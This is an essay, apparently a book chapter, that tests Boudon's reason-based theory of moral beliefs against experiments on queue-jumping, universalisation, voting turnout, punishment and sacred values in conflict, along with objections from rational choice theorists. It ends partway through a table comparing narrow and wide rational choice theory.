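People have thousands of beliefs, and in Boudon's theory some of them are the reasons for others. Opp objects that the theory gives no way to tell which. He imagines Swiss tennis fans who believe that Roger Federer will win the next Wimbledon. They also believe that he was among the top five players a few months earlier, that he plays better on grass than his rivals, that unemployment is lower in Switzerland than in Britain, and that Federer is married. Anyone would guess that the first two of these other beliefs are the fans' reasons and the last two are not, but that guess comes from common sense. The theory has no rule for identifying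 the causes of a belief or for predicting which belief a given set of reasons will produce.

As a result, Opp argues, the theory is difficult or impossible to refute. If a sociologist fails to find the reasons for a belief, he can say that he was unlucky or not clever enough. If he looks long enough, he will always find some other beliefs that might have caused it. Boudon adds to the difficulty by admitting that passions and other "irrational" factors can produce beliefs too, without saying which factor produces which belief. Sociologists can ask people for their reasons, but Boudon and Opp agree that the answers may be rationalisations.

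Boudon has a partial answer to the tennis example. He is looking for reasons *for* a belief, and hardly anyone sees the Swiss unemployment rate as a reason to expect a victory at Wimbledon. Opp finds this criterion too vague, although it does exclude the most clearly irrelevant candidates. It is harder to choose among several beliefs that all seem relevant. A fan may think that Federer is the best player on grass and also be a patriot who wants a Swiss champion. His opinion of Federer's game supports the prediction that Federer will win, but his patriotism may explain why he makes it. The same problem arises for Mills's clerks, who could have believed both that the desks were unfair and that the supervisor's favourites would win promotion.

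### Proposed repairs

Boudon suggested a procedure based on an example of Weber's. An observer who sees a man chopping wood in his yard may suppose that the man is cold and wants to light a fire. If the day is warm, the observer must reject this explanation and try others until one fits everything he can see. Boudon says the observer may conclude that the man has a compulsion to chop wood only if he can find no understandable reason.

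This procedure eliminates bad explanations, but it favours reasons from the start. The man on the warm day may be preparing for winter, getting some exercise, or avoiding his family. An inventive observer can always think of another reason, and so never has to consider the compulsion.

Opp looks for a selection rule in balance theory, which comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider. According to this theory, people find some combinations of attitudes unpleasant and try to get rid of them with as few changes as possible. Suppose a man has no opinion about the rain ritual but likes a friend who believes in it. He can adopt his friend's belief, which takes one change, or he can reject the belief and end the friendship, which takes two. Balance theory predicts that he will adopt it. His opinion that apples are healthy plays no part, because it has no connection with the friend or the ritual. (Opp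 concludes that people maximise utility even in what they believe.)

That is a definite prediction, but it may not save Boudon's theory. A man who believes in the ritual for the sake of a friendship does not believe in it for a reason he considers valid for everyone. Balance theory can also include other beliefs, such as religious doctrines that support the ritual, and in those cases it comes closer to a system of reasons. But if friendship predicted people's beliefs better than doctrine did, that would be evidence against Boudon.

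Manzo (2012), in *Reason-based explanations and analytical sociology*, separates two problems with explaining beliefs by reasons. The first is that a sociologist may keep adjusting the reasons until they fit. Opp had earlier proposed collecting data on whether people really have those reasons, and revising the explanation if they do not. Manzo accepts that this makes an explanation refutable, but it does not solve the second problem, which is that the sociologist cannot predict what people will believe. A sociologist who allows only self-interested reasons can make such predictions by working out from people's circumstances what would benefit them. Boudon gave up this advantage when he allowed reasons of every kind.

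When Manzo raised the problem, Boudon replied that nobody can prove a theory true, and that a critic who dislikes a theory should find a better one. Manzo rightly thought this reply did not address the problem, since it does not help anyone predict which reasons people will have.

Manzo himself proposes looking for "reason triggers", circumstances or mental states that make certain reasons more likely to occur to people. One of the three kinds he suggests is the mental shortcuts people use when information is limited. For example, if bad outcomes are rare, people may have good reasons to think they are better at avoiding risk than they are. Another is the need to belong to a group. We would expect people who worry about their place in a group to express different convictions in different company and to change their minds when their friends change.

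Emotions are the third. Manzo cites the psychologist Susan Fiske, who found that people tend to feel envy when they compare themselves with those above them, and that envious people tend to see the rich as competent but cold. He infers that people in the lower and middle classes may be more likely to believe the rich gained their wealth unfairly.

These proposals would let sociologists make predictions before they collect data. But they also make the triggers a competing explanation of the belief. Boudon thought that the anger in Mills's office followed from the clerks' reasons. If envy leads people to think of reasons why the rich do not deserve their money, the emotion comes first. Manzo notes that Boudon accepted influence in both directions. When the emotion comes first, a successful prediction from envy does not show that reasons produced the belief, because the envious person might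 have condemned the rich whatever arguments came to mind.

### Is the theory testable?

The general principle that people believe what they see strong reasons to believe is not testable as it stands. It is compatible with any moral belief, because one can always suppose that the believer had some half-conscious reason. Manzo says that it is, strictly speaking, a framework for building explanations and not a theory, and Opp similarly calls it an "orienting hypothesis". The framework can still be useful because it leads sociologists to look for the arguments behind beliefs that they might otherwise have attributed to touchiness or a primitive mentality.

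Particular systems of reasons, however, can be tested. Once Boudon has written down why people think miners should earn more than soldiers, a researcher can change one premise and see whether the opinion changes. She could invent two countries that are identical except that one honours its dead miners as it honours its soldiers, and describe each country to a different group of people. If Boudon's system is right, people should favour a smaller wage gap in the country that honours its miners. If both groups favour the same gap, the lack of honours was not one of their reasons. The researcher would have to state the prediction first, so that nobody could supply a new reason afterwards.

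The same method could test Boudon's explanation of the quarrels in Mills's office. An employer could seat some clerks with colleagues who do identical work and others with colleagues who do different work, then give one person in each room the best desk. Boudon's explanation predicts more anger in the rooms where everyone does identical work. If the clerks were equally angry in both kinds of room, his explanation would be wrong, even though it would be easy to think of another reason for their anger.

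## Why do people condemn thefts and queue-jumping that cost them nothing?

Boudon used theft to argue that some moral reasons have nothing to do with consequences. Mandeville had named locksmiths and lawyers among those who benefit from theft. Boudon added insurers, who get business from it, and poor people, who can buy stolen electronic goods for less than the full price that richer people pay. He also thought that theft stimulates demand, so unemployment would be even higher without it. He concluded that nobody could become certain that theft is wrong by adding up its effects.

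Some economists reply that people condemn theft because they fear for their own property. But fear differs from indignation, and Boudon raised two further objections. First, indignation depends less on how much was stolen than on who the victim was, so even a small theft from someone who cannot defend himself causes outrage. Second, he thought people would still consider theft wrong in a society where it was so rare that nobody feared it.

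In Boudon's own explanation, the social order rests on matching rewards to contributions, and a thief violates the terms of social exchange by using illegitimate coercion to reward himself. He thought this also explained why victims find trivial thefts unbearable and why petty crime bothers the public so much.

Mandeville's list overstates the benefits of theft. A householder who spends €200 on a lock cannot spend it on shoes, so the locksmith gains what the shoemaker loses. The list also leaves out some large harms. People who fear thieves stay at home at night and have less reason to make or save things that others may take. A consequentialist can defend a general rule against theft even if a few thefts do more good than harm, because thieves are bad judges of which thefts those are.

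Boudon's argument requires that some people condemn theft while believing that it does no harm overall, but presumably few people think that thieves reduce unemployment. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) treats armed robbery as a simple case of harm, in which each robbery lowers total welfare by roughly the same amount.

Boudon's objections to the economists are better, but they count only against the idea that people condemn theft because they fear for their own property. Harm to the victim could still explain the condemnation, since a small theft may hurt a frail pensioner more than a large one hurts a banker, and a theft would hurt its victim even in a society where nobody feared theft. Boudon's own principle is also incomplete, because heirs and lottery winners receive rewards without contributing anything, and hardly anyone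 calls them thieves. He can answer that they coerced nobody, but then much of the explanation depends on what makes coercion illegitimate, which he does not explain.

Boudon makes a similar argument about political corruption. Corruption costs an ordinary citizen little, and the cost is invisible, yet governments fall because they seem too soft on it. Boudon explains this by saying that people think a good government serves the governed and not itself. But he counts only the cost to one citizen. A fraud that costs each of fifty million taxpayers ten cents costs them five million euros in total, and voters who care about the whole country could condemn it for that reason.

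### Time lost in a queue

Queue-jumping is a better case for Boudon. He gave no measurements, but he observed that people are likely to rebuke a queue-jumper, even one who delays them little or not at all. He also claimed that their irritation grows with the length of the queue, although the inconvenience to each of them tends to shrink. In a queue of five, one extra customer adds a fifth to the last person's wait, but in a queue of fifty he adds only a fiftieth. Boudon thought that people object to the unjustified advantage, which is presumably bigger in a longer queue.

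Suppose each customer takes two minutes to serve, and a man who should have joined the end of a queue of fifty goes straight to the front. He delays fifty people by two minutes each but saves himself a hundred minutes, so the total waiting time does not change. A utilitarian who counted only minutes would have no objection, however long the queue. One who also counted other effects could object that he makes fifty people angry, or that queues would break down if everybody behaved like him. By contrast, the harm to the victim of a theft is obvious.

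### Intruders in New York

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, studied reactions to queue-jumping in real queues and published the results with colleagues in 1986. According to *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, his assistants went to 129 queues in New York, at railway stations, betting shops and other places. An assistant approached the gap between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral tone, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," stepped in and faced forward. The assistant left after a minute, or sooner if somebody objected. In about half of the queues, nobody reacted, not even with a dirty look.

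Sometimes two assistants pushed in together. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, reproduce the percentage of people in each position who objected:

| Position in the queue | One intruder | Two intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Second person ahead of the intrusion | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Directly ahead | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Directly behind | 36.4% | 86.9% |
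| Second person behind | 14.3% | 43.5% |
| Third person behind | 0% | 9.1% |
| Fourth person behind | 0% | 0% |

Everybody behind the intruder lost the same amount of time, but the person directly behind objected much more often than anyone further back. The person directly ahead lost nothing but still objected in more than a fifth of the queues. With one intruder, people directly ahead objected more often than the second person behind, though judging by the percentages, only by about five people to three. So personal loss cannot be the only reason people object.

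Their own delay does seem to be one reason people object, though. When a second intruder doubled the delay, objections from the person directly behind rose from 36% to 87%. Objections from people ahead, who lost nothing either way, hardly changed. If people had cared only about the broken rule, a second intruder should have had a similar effect on both groups.

But people can think queue-jumping is wrong without objecting to it. Confronting a stranger takes some courage, and people may leave it to whoever stands closest. In some queues, one of Milgram's assistants was already standing directly behind the gap and said nothing. With two intruders, 20% of the people just behind the assistant objected, compared with 43.5% of people in the same position when a real customer stood in front of them. Perhaps they took the assistant's silence as permission, or perhaps they were angry but thought it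 was not their place to speak.

### Is it the delay or the injustice?

In 1992, Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc investigated whether people resent queue-jumpers because of the lost time or because a queue is a small social system with its own rules. They ran four studies, one of them at Grand Central Station in New York. *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports that they also looked at delays caused by the service provider, such as a bank teller closing for a break. People generally did not mind these delays much and put them down to a business rule. Leclerc concluded that social justice matters as well as time.

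People complain less about a teller's break than about a queue-jumper, although the break can delay them just as long. This counts against explaining their anger by lost time alone, but it does not show that they ignore consequences. They may think that breaks do some good because tellers need rest. They may also complain less about a teller because complaining is less likely to work.

Surveys can measure disapproval of queue-jumping even among people who would not dare to object. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, studied people waiting overnight for good places at U2 concerts. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports that they asked 238 fans in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta how they would react to various intrusions. Fans said they would be just as upset if somebody pushed in behind them as in front, even though an intruder behind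 would not affect their own place. They said they would be more upset by a stranger than by a friend for whom somebody had saved a place, and more upset if they had been waiting longer.

People gave these answers about imaginary intruders and may have exaggerated their concern for others. Still, the answers suggest that many of the people who stayed silent in Milgram's queues may have disapproved.

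Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco suspected a more practical motive. An intruder anywhere might throw the whole queue into chaos, and then fans could lose their own places. Boudon accepts a similar explanation from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who said children disapprove of cheating at marbles because it ruins a game they enjoy. But fans at the front would lose the most if the queue collapsed, so if this were the motive, we might expect them to be the most upset. In the Philadelphia survey, fans' position in the queue made no difference to how upset they were.

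*Cutting in Line* gives another version of the practical motive, using a mathematical model. It derives conditions under which customers would decide for themselves, without a manager, when to push in and when to let others do so. In the repeated version of the model, the same customers meet repeatedly, and each cares about the burden of waiting now and later. A customer who may be in a hurry next week therefore has a reason to let an urgent customer through today. Self-interest could therefore sustain such customs among the regulars at a bank. The model fits strangers at a railway station less well, and it does not show what motivates people in either place.

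### When people let others push in

People condemn only some queue-jumping. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) presented 25 reasons for going to the front of a queue at a delicatessen, a bathroom or an airport. One customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another, a second was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and a third just wanted a sandwich. Participants said whether each person could skip the queue. They also rated how skipping it would affect that person and the people waiting, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same. The researchers analysed answers from 301 people.

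Approval of pushing in varied by degrees from one excuse to another. Not everyone followed the rule "never push in", since that would have meant rejecting every excuse, and a simple exception, such as allowing people who do not want the main service, did not explain the answers either. People were less likely to approve of pushing in when they expected worse effects, and their verdicts correlated most strongly with their answers about what would happen if everyone did it.

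This is what we would expect if people considered the effects before judging. But someone who already disapproves of an intruder may predict bad effects because of that disapproval. Awad and colleagues asked half of the participants for their verdicts first and the other half for their ratings first, and the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts. The researchers took this to mean that people had already considered the effects when they judged. The order would also make no difference if the ratings had no influence on the verdicts.

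### "What if everyone did that?"

Universalisation means deciding whether an act is acceptable by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. Boudon denied that people condemn theft this way. Levine and colleagues say the same of robbery, and argue that universalisation matters most for acts that do harm only if many people do them.

In one of their experiments, 20 vacationers fish in the same lake. A new hook would let them catch many more fish. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. One of them, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version of the story, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but don't because they worry about the fish.

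John does no harm in either version. Yet 76% of participants found his behaviour acceptable when nobody else was interested in using the hook, and only 44% did when everybody was. The result fits universalisation, because the fish would die out only if many people wanted to use the hook and felt free to do so.

Levine and colleagues tested whether participants took the others' restraint as a sign of a rule against the hook. They told all participants that the others preferred traditional fishing and would not use the hook. They told one group that the fish would die out if more than five people used it, and another that any number could use it safely. John's behaviour was acceptable to 51% of the first group and 93% of the second. The others' refusal alone cannot explain this difference, because they refused in both stories.

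Boudon could explain this differently. When the others hold back to save the fish, John takes a reward without a contribution, because he benefits from their sacrifice and makes none himself. He gets no such benefit when the others don't want more fish, since they sacrifice nothing, or when the hook is always safe, since their restraint protects nothing. Some participants did think in terms of fairness. In the first experiment, when Levine and colleagues offered them several explanations of why John was wrong to use the hook, 56% accepted that it was unfair, but 86% accepted that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it.

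Both explanations apply only to some people. In a later experiment, each participant judged John's use of the hook several times, with different numbers of fishermen interested in using it. Fifty-five percent always found his behaviour acceptable and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their verdicts, mostly at the point where the fish would die out if every interested person used the hook.

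### Rules, outcomes and universalisation together

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, returned to queues to compare universalisation with the actual effects of an act. They made short videos of a game in which eight characters queue to collect water and one leaves the queue and heads straight for it. Some of the 39 maps have plenty of room around the water, while others have only a narrow path. They calculated how the character's behaviour affected everyone's time and how many places others lost. They also simulated what would happen if all eight felt free to leave the queue.

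Forty-nine people judged the character's behaviour. All of them accepted leaving the queue in at least some maps, so none treated the rule as absolute. The model that best predicted their average verdicts combined universalisation (the simulated results of everyone leaving the queue) with several measures of the actual effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with those verdicts, compared with 0.84 without universalisation. The improvement is modest, but universalisation helped to predict the individual verdicts of 64% of participants. The number of places lost helped for 59% and the total effect on everyone's time for 51%, so many people seem to use more than one test.

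In one map, the character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This saves the group time overall and delays the others only slightly, but participants thought it was wrong. If everyone had rushed for the path, they would have blocked it and all been worse off.

It is not obvious how people could work this out, since each character's best route depends on what the other seven do. The more recent study *How do People Universalize?* compares people's judgements with simulations in which the characters use planning methods ranging from quick rules of thumb to a more exhaustive search.

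### Which consequences do these cases rule out?

The evidence is strongest against the theory that people condemn an act only because of what they personally stand to gain or lose from it. Kwon's participants had no stake in who got water first in a video game. The U2 fans would have lost no place to somebody who pushed in behind them. Losing something may make a person angrier or more likely to speak up, but she can condemn an intruder even when she loses nothing.

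The benefits of holding the belief are harder to rule out. A fan who condemns queue-jumpers may win the trust of the people she is about to queue with overnight. Participants in an anonymous online experiment have much less to gain this way, but they may answer out of habits that benefit them elsewhere.

The experiments rule out only one theory about effects on people in general, which is that people always judge an act by its own actual effects. Many people condemn John, who harms nobody, and the character on the narrow path, who saves the group time. But anyone who condemns them because of what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same is still thinking about consequences. Rule utilitarians, who judge acts by the effects of general rules, reason in much the same way. Kwon and colleagues found that universalisation predicted verdicts best when they scored the imagined results by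 everyone's total time, though a score that counted only the delays did almost as well.

Another interpretation is that people are asking what everyone could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on agreement in moral thinking, classes universalisation as this kind of reasoning. A person who reasons this way may object to John because he claims a freedom he could not grant to the others, and the fish matter because they explain why nobody would agree to it.

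The 18% of people who never accepted the hook come closest to the evidence Boudon needs. They condemned John for using it even when nobody else wanted to, so neither his fishing nor letting everyone use the hook would have harmed the lake. They may have had a principle that did not depend on consequences, or they may just have disliked the new hook.

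## Why do people vote, punish and refuse offers when it does not pay?

Voting takes time and refusing an offer means giving up money, so both are better evidence of what people will sacrifice for a moral belief than condemning a video game character, which requires no sacrifice. Voting was also the first case Boudon used against cost-benefit explanations, because millions of people vote in large electorates even though one vote almost never changes the result.

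### The paradox of voting

In 1968 the American political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put the decision to vote into a formula:

R = pB − C + D

R is the net reward a person gets from voting, and on this theory she votes if R is above zero. B is how much better off she will be if her candidate wins, p is the chance that her vote decides the election, C is the time and trouble voting takes, and D is the satisfaction of having done her duty.

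Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at €20,000, has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, and spends €10 worth of her time going to the polling station. Then pB, her expected benefit from deciding the election, is a fifth of a cent, and without D, the satisfaction of doing her duty, she loses €9.998 by voting. She would have to value the victory at more than €100 million for the trip to pay off. Her decision to vote therefore depends almost entirely on D. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, accept that theories of self-interest generally fail to predict substantial turnout unless they include this satisfaction.

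But people get satisfaction from doing their duty only if they think they have one. So the formula takes for granted the moral belief that Boudon wants to explain.

In 1974 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina tried to explain voting without appealing to duty. They proposed that people vote to avoid regret. Somebody who votes needlessly wastes half an hour, but somebody who stays at home and sees her candidate lose by one vote may never forgive herself. Boudon compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence however unlikely it is, because the loss from wrongly betting against it would be immense. He notes that nobody has seriously used the wager to explain why people believe in God. He grants that people reason this way when they buy fire insurance, which is cheap and covers a rare disaster. With voting, though, he thinks the chance of casting the deciding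 vote is so small that there is practically no risk of regret. Many people also vote even when they find the candidates unattractive or hardly different.

Boudon's point about the tiny chance only partly answers Ferejohn and Fiorina, because their voter compares the worst regret that each choice could bring and ignores how likely it is. But that is a strange way to make decisions, since anyone who followed it consistently would never cross a road to buy a newspaper, in case they were killed. Boudon's point about the candidates is better, because a person who hardly cares who wins has little to regret.

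Einar Overbye suggested in 1995 that people vote to protect their reputations. Boudon calls this ad hoc and self-contradictory. If voters' neighbours are rational and self-interested too, they must also see that a single vote is useless, so they have no reason to think badly of someone who abstains. A defender could answer that everyone gains from a democracy in which other people vote, and so has a reason to shame those who don't. But shaming one neighbour is no more likely to change the result of an election than voting is. The theory seems to require that people already disapprove of abstention for some other reason.

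According to Demeulenaere, Boudon thinks people know their vote makes no difference but cast it out of respect for the democratic principles they accept. This would explain why people vote when they dislike all the candidates. It doesn't show that consequences are irrelevant, because Boudon again considers mainly the consequences for the voter. If the better candidate would make each of 50 million citizens €100 better off, the total benefit would be €5 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of producing it is worth €500. The consequences alone could then give a voter reason to spend €10 worth of her time voting, if she cared about everybody and was fairly sure which candidate was better.

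### Duty and social pressure

Surveys support the view that many people vote because they feel they ought to. In *To Vote or Not to Vote?* (2000), the political scientist André Blais reported that large majorities of the people he surveyed thought voting was a duty. What people expected to gain or lose by voting mattered mainly to those with a weak sense of duty. The model of frame selection, a sociological theory on which a strong norm can stop people from weighing gains and losses at all, predicts the same pattern.

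People may exaggerate their sense of duty to an interviewer. Blais and Robert Young had earlier found better evidence in an experiment with students during the 1993 Canadian election campaign. Some classes heard a short talk on the paradox of voting, which argued that voting is not worth the effort because one vote makes no difference. The talk lowered turnout by seven percentage points, mainly because it weakened the students' sense of duty. So an argument changed a moral belief, as Boudon would expect, and that change affected what people did. But if the students' sense of duty had rested entirely on democratic principles, an argument about the effect of one vote should not have weakened it.

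Gerber and colleagues tested the effect of reputation on a much larger scale, before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006. Most of the statewide candidates had no opponent, so voters had even less reason than usual to think their votes would affect the result. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the study in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. The researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 households to receive one of four letters and another 100,000 to receive nothing. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote. The researchers then used public records to check who had voted.

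| What the letter contained | Increase in turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The appeal to civic duty only | 1.8 |
| The appeal, and a notice that researchers were studying turnout | 2.5 |
| The appeal, and the household's own voting record | 4.9 |
| The appeal, and the neighbours' voting records | 8.1 |

The last two letters also warned that people would find out after the election who had voted. Turnout was 29.7% among registered voters in households that got no letter. J-PAL estimates that each extra vote from the letter about neighbours cost $1.93, compared with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing.

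Boudon was therefore wrong to dismiss reputation. Some people vote only because they think others might find out if they didn't. His objection still has some force, because the letter could embarrass people only if they expected their neighbours to disapprove of abstention. Fear of disapproval explains why people comply with a norm, but not why their neighbours disapprove of those who don't.

The experiment also measured acts, whereas Boudon's theory is mainly about beliefs. Turnout records do not show whether the recipients thought that voting was a duty. Some probably believed it all along and needed prompting, while others may have thought the idea silly and voted to avoid trouble with their neighbours. Even when their neighbours would be told whether they had voted, more than 60% of registered voters stayed at home, and Blais's surveys suggest that many of them would have agreed that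 voting is a duty. The small effect of the first letter is not a fair measure of moral reasons either, since most people had already heard the reason it gave many times.

The letter about neighbours still raised turnout in three later elections, the last in August 2008, but not in the presidential election that November. People may have kept voting out of habit, because they feared another letter, or because they had come to take the duty more seriously.

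### Deterrence and desert

Punishment gives a better test, because different reasons for punishing make different facts relevant. Someone who punishes to deter crime should care how often criminals get caught. If only one embezzler in ten goes to prison, a two-year sentence averages out to less than three months per embezzler, so courts must impose longer sentences to deter others. Someone who thinks offenders should get what they deserve will ask how wicked the crime was, not how hard it is to detect.

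In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) gave 336 Princeton students short descriptions of a crime. Some read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. The crime was either easy or hard to detect. In another version the offender was always an embezzler, who either passed the money to his company's underpaid factory workers abroad or spent it on lavish living and gambling debts. A third version varied how much publicity the sentence would get, because a sentence can deter other people only if they hear about it.

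The students rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave the more blameworthy offenders 5.4, which corresponds to slightly more than a year in prison, and the less blameworthy ones 4.1, which corresponds to several months. The facts relevant to deterrence made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, 96 students sentenced the same offender three times, first as they saw fit, and then once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. Their own sentences averaged 3.8, almost the same as the 3.7 they gave when thinking about desert but lower than the 4.8 they gave when thinking about deterrence.

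These students supported both desert and deterrence. In a third experiment, with 351 participants, they rated their support for desert at 5.4 out of 7 and for deterrence at 4.7. They also thought that a company with an embezzler should put more resources into preventing future crimes than into catching the culprit. But the sentences they chose followed only desert.

*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) repeated the comparison with nationally representative samples. The sentences that 133 people chose again followed what the offender deserved, and did not correlate with the reasons they gave for punishing. Another 125 people rated laws designed to deter as fair in the abstract but often rejected them once they saw them applied. The materials included a school policy of expelling every pupil who broke the drug rules, whatever the drug or amount. After an earlier study of mock jurors,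 Carlsmith had said that "people don't seem to know why they punish" (Science News, *Why people punish*).

These results count against explanations based on social benefit as well as self-interest. The participants had nothing to gain from any of the sentences, and they also ignored facts that affect how much good a sentence does for society. The results support Boudon more directly than the experiments on queues and fishing do, because a person who says "he deserves it" is giving a reason based on the crime, not on any result of punishing it.

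Someone who believes that people punish to deter could reply that toxic waste does more harm than embezzlement, so society has more reason to prevent it. Carlsmith and colleagues answer that this changes the theory too much, since a strict follower of Jeremy Bentham would consider the seriousness of a crime irrelevant. That is unfair to Bentham, who thought that worse crimes justified heavier penalties. They have a better answer in the version where both offenders embezzled and only their motives differed. The man who helped the factory workers got 3.7 and the gambler got 4.5. Even here, a utilitarian might be more lenient to the first man because his theft did some good.

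The students may have wanted to deter crime but not known how. When they tried to think like believers in deterrence, they raised every sentence, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. But Carlsmith and colleagues also gave another 138 students a simpler reason for deterrence, that a crime had become more common, and the sentences they gave hardly changed.

Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) also tested whether people punish to keep dangerous offenders locked up. They varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes in future, and this did not affect sentences either. The exception was a man whose brain tumour had caused his violence, whom people did want to lock up to prevent further harm. People could evidently reason about consequences when they thought that nobody deserved to suffer, which fits Boudon's idea that they sometimes rank such reasons below others.

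### What people say about punishment

The same experiments show that the reasons people give can be misleading. Participants praised deterrence but did not favour longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect, even though deterrence would require them.

The death penalty is a similar case. Demeulenaere thought that supporters might change their minds if they found it ineffective, but Carlsmith and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross that suggests otherwise. Supporters most often named deterrence as their reason, but evidence that executions do not deter left their attitudes unchanged. They may have had another reason, such as a belief that some criminals deserve to die, or they may have wanted executions first and looked for a respectable reason afterwards.

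People's stated reasons still had some value. In the 2002 experiments, students who favoured deterrence over desert were slightly more attentive to the facts relevant to deterrence. People may also have been answering two different questions. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think about deterrence when they consider what the law should be and about desert when they judge a particular offender. If so, a woman who says that prisons exist to deter crime may be right about why she votes for more prisons, and would be wrong only if she thought she would sentence a thief on the same basis.

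A recommended sentence fits Boudon's theory better than turnout does, because it expresses an opinion about what punishment is fitting and so is close to a moral belief. But it is less clear that reasons produced it. In the first experiment, the students' moral outrage and their judgment of the crime's seriousness statistically accounted for the whole difference between the harsh and mild sentences. Boudon would say that the students were outraged because they saw strong reasons to be. But the outrage may have come first, and they may have picked a sentence to match it.

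### Offers that people refuse

None of these participants had to pay for the punishment they recommended, but in the ultimatum game punishing someone costs money. An experimenter puts up 100 francs, and one player proposes how to divide it with another. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Boudon says that rational choice theory predicts a division such as 70 to 30, whereas most people propose equal shares. A purely self-interested second player would in fact accept a single franc. The equal proposals are weak evidence of fairness, because the first player may be afraid of a refusal. The refusals are better evidence, because players often turn down small shares and so give up money to leave the other player with nothing. But they may do it out of anger as easily as from a principle about fair division.

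Some people say they would refuse any offer, however large. Psychologists call the things they will not trade "sacred values", whether or not these are religious. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied these values among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issue they read about, but some were also absolutists, who ruled out a trade no matter how great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% said that Jews must never give up any part of the Land of Israel. Absolutists made up 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

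The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. In one of the experiments with settlers, the basic deal was that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, there would be two states, and Israel would take in no refugees. The second version added that the United States would pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. In the third, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them. This concession had little practical value for Israel, since it would not have to take in refugees under the basic deal anyway.

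The extra benefit made participants who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less favourable to violent opposition, as an economist would expect. It made the absolutists angrier and more favourable to violence. The same thing happened when Palestinian students read that Israel would pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years if the Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

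Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of what they had been under the basic deal. Among the refugees, the odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work.

An ordinary cost-benefit explanation does not easily explain why absolutists liked a deal less when it included a billion dollars a year and more when it included a few words from the enemy. If they had been pretending to be insulted in the hope of a higher price, they would have had little reason to soften when the other side offered only words. Bargaining was still worth considering, because people in earlier laboratory experiments, mostly American students, had compromised on such values fairly easily, which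 led some psychologists to call the values "pseudosacred".

Ginges and colleagues measured how people said they felt about imaginary deals and how much support for violence they expected. These answers are closer to moral beliefs than to acts. Nobody turned down real money, and a father who is furious at an imaginary offer of $1,000 a year might accept a real one. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so the absolutists may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the sacred value, such as how much they distrusted the other side.

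In later work, Atran reports that material incentives can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians (Library of Social Science, 2018). The values need not start out as religious. His two examples are Iran's right to nuclear capability and the Palestinian refugees' right of return (The Dish, *Sacred Conflicts*, 2012). But he did this later research with Ginges and Douglas Medin, who also worked on the original experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

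Atran does not draw Boudon's conclusion. He writes that sacred values "inspire non-rational exertions independent of likely outcomes". The disagreement is partly verbal, because Atran seems to use "rational" to mean what Weber called instrumentally rational. But the two also disagree about whether the absolutists have reasons, and the absolutists' refusal to trade does not show who is right.

The symbolic concessions are the best evidence that reasons were involved. If an absolutist thinks that neither side should have to give up what it holds sacred unless the other does the same, the enemy's concession removes one of his objections to the deal, while money does not. He may also just be less angry with an enemy who shows some respect. In interviews with the researchers in June 2006, leading figures on both sides talked as if recognition had to come before bargaining. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman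 for the Hamas-led government, wanted Israel to apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and said they could then discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

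## Can a broader theory of costs and benefits explain these cases?

Boudon's examples count against the idea that people hold and act on moral beliefs for their own gain. Opp replies that this idea is only the narrow version of rational choice theory, a family of theories in which people choose what they expect will best serve their preferences. He thinks a wide version can explain voting, the quarrels over desks, and moral beliefs themselves.

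In every version, preferences and constraints determine what people do, and people choose the option with the highest utility, meaning the one they value most. The versions differ on four points:

| | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Their own gain | Anything, including other people's welfare and doing their duty |
| What constrains them | Material limits, such as income | Also other people's expectations and disapproval |
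| What they know | The situation as it is | The situation as they believe it to be, rightly or wrongly |
| What they choose | What is in fact best for them | What seems best to them |

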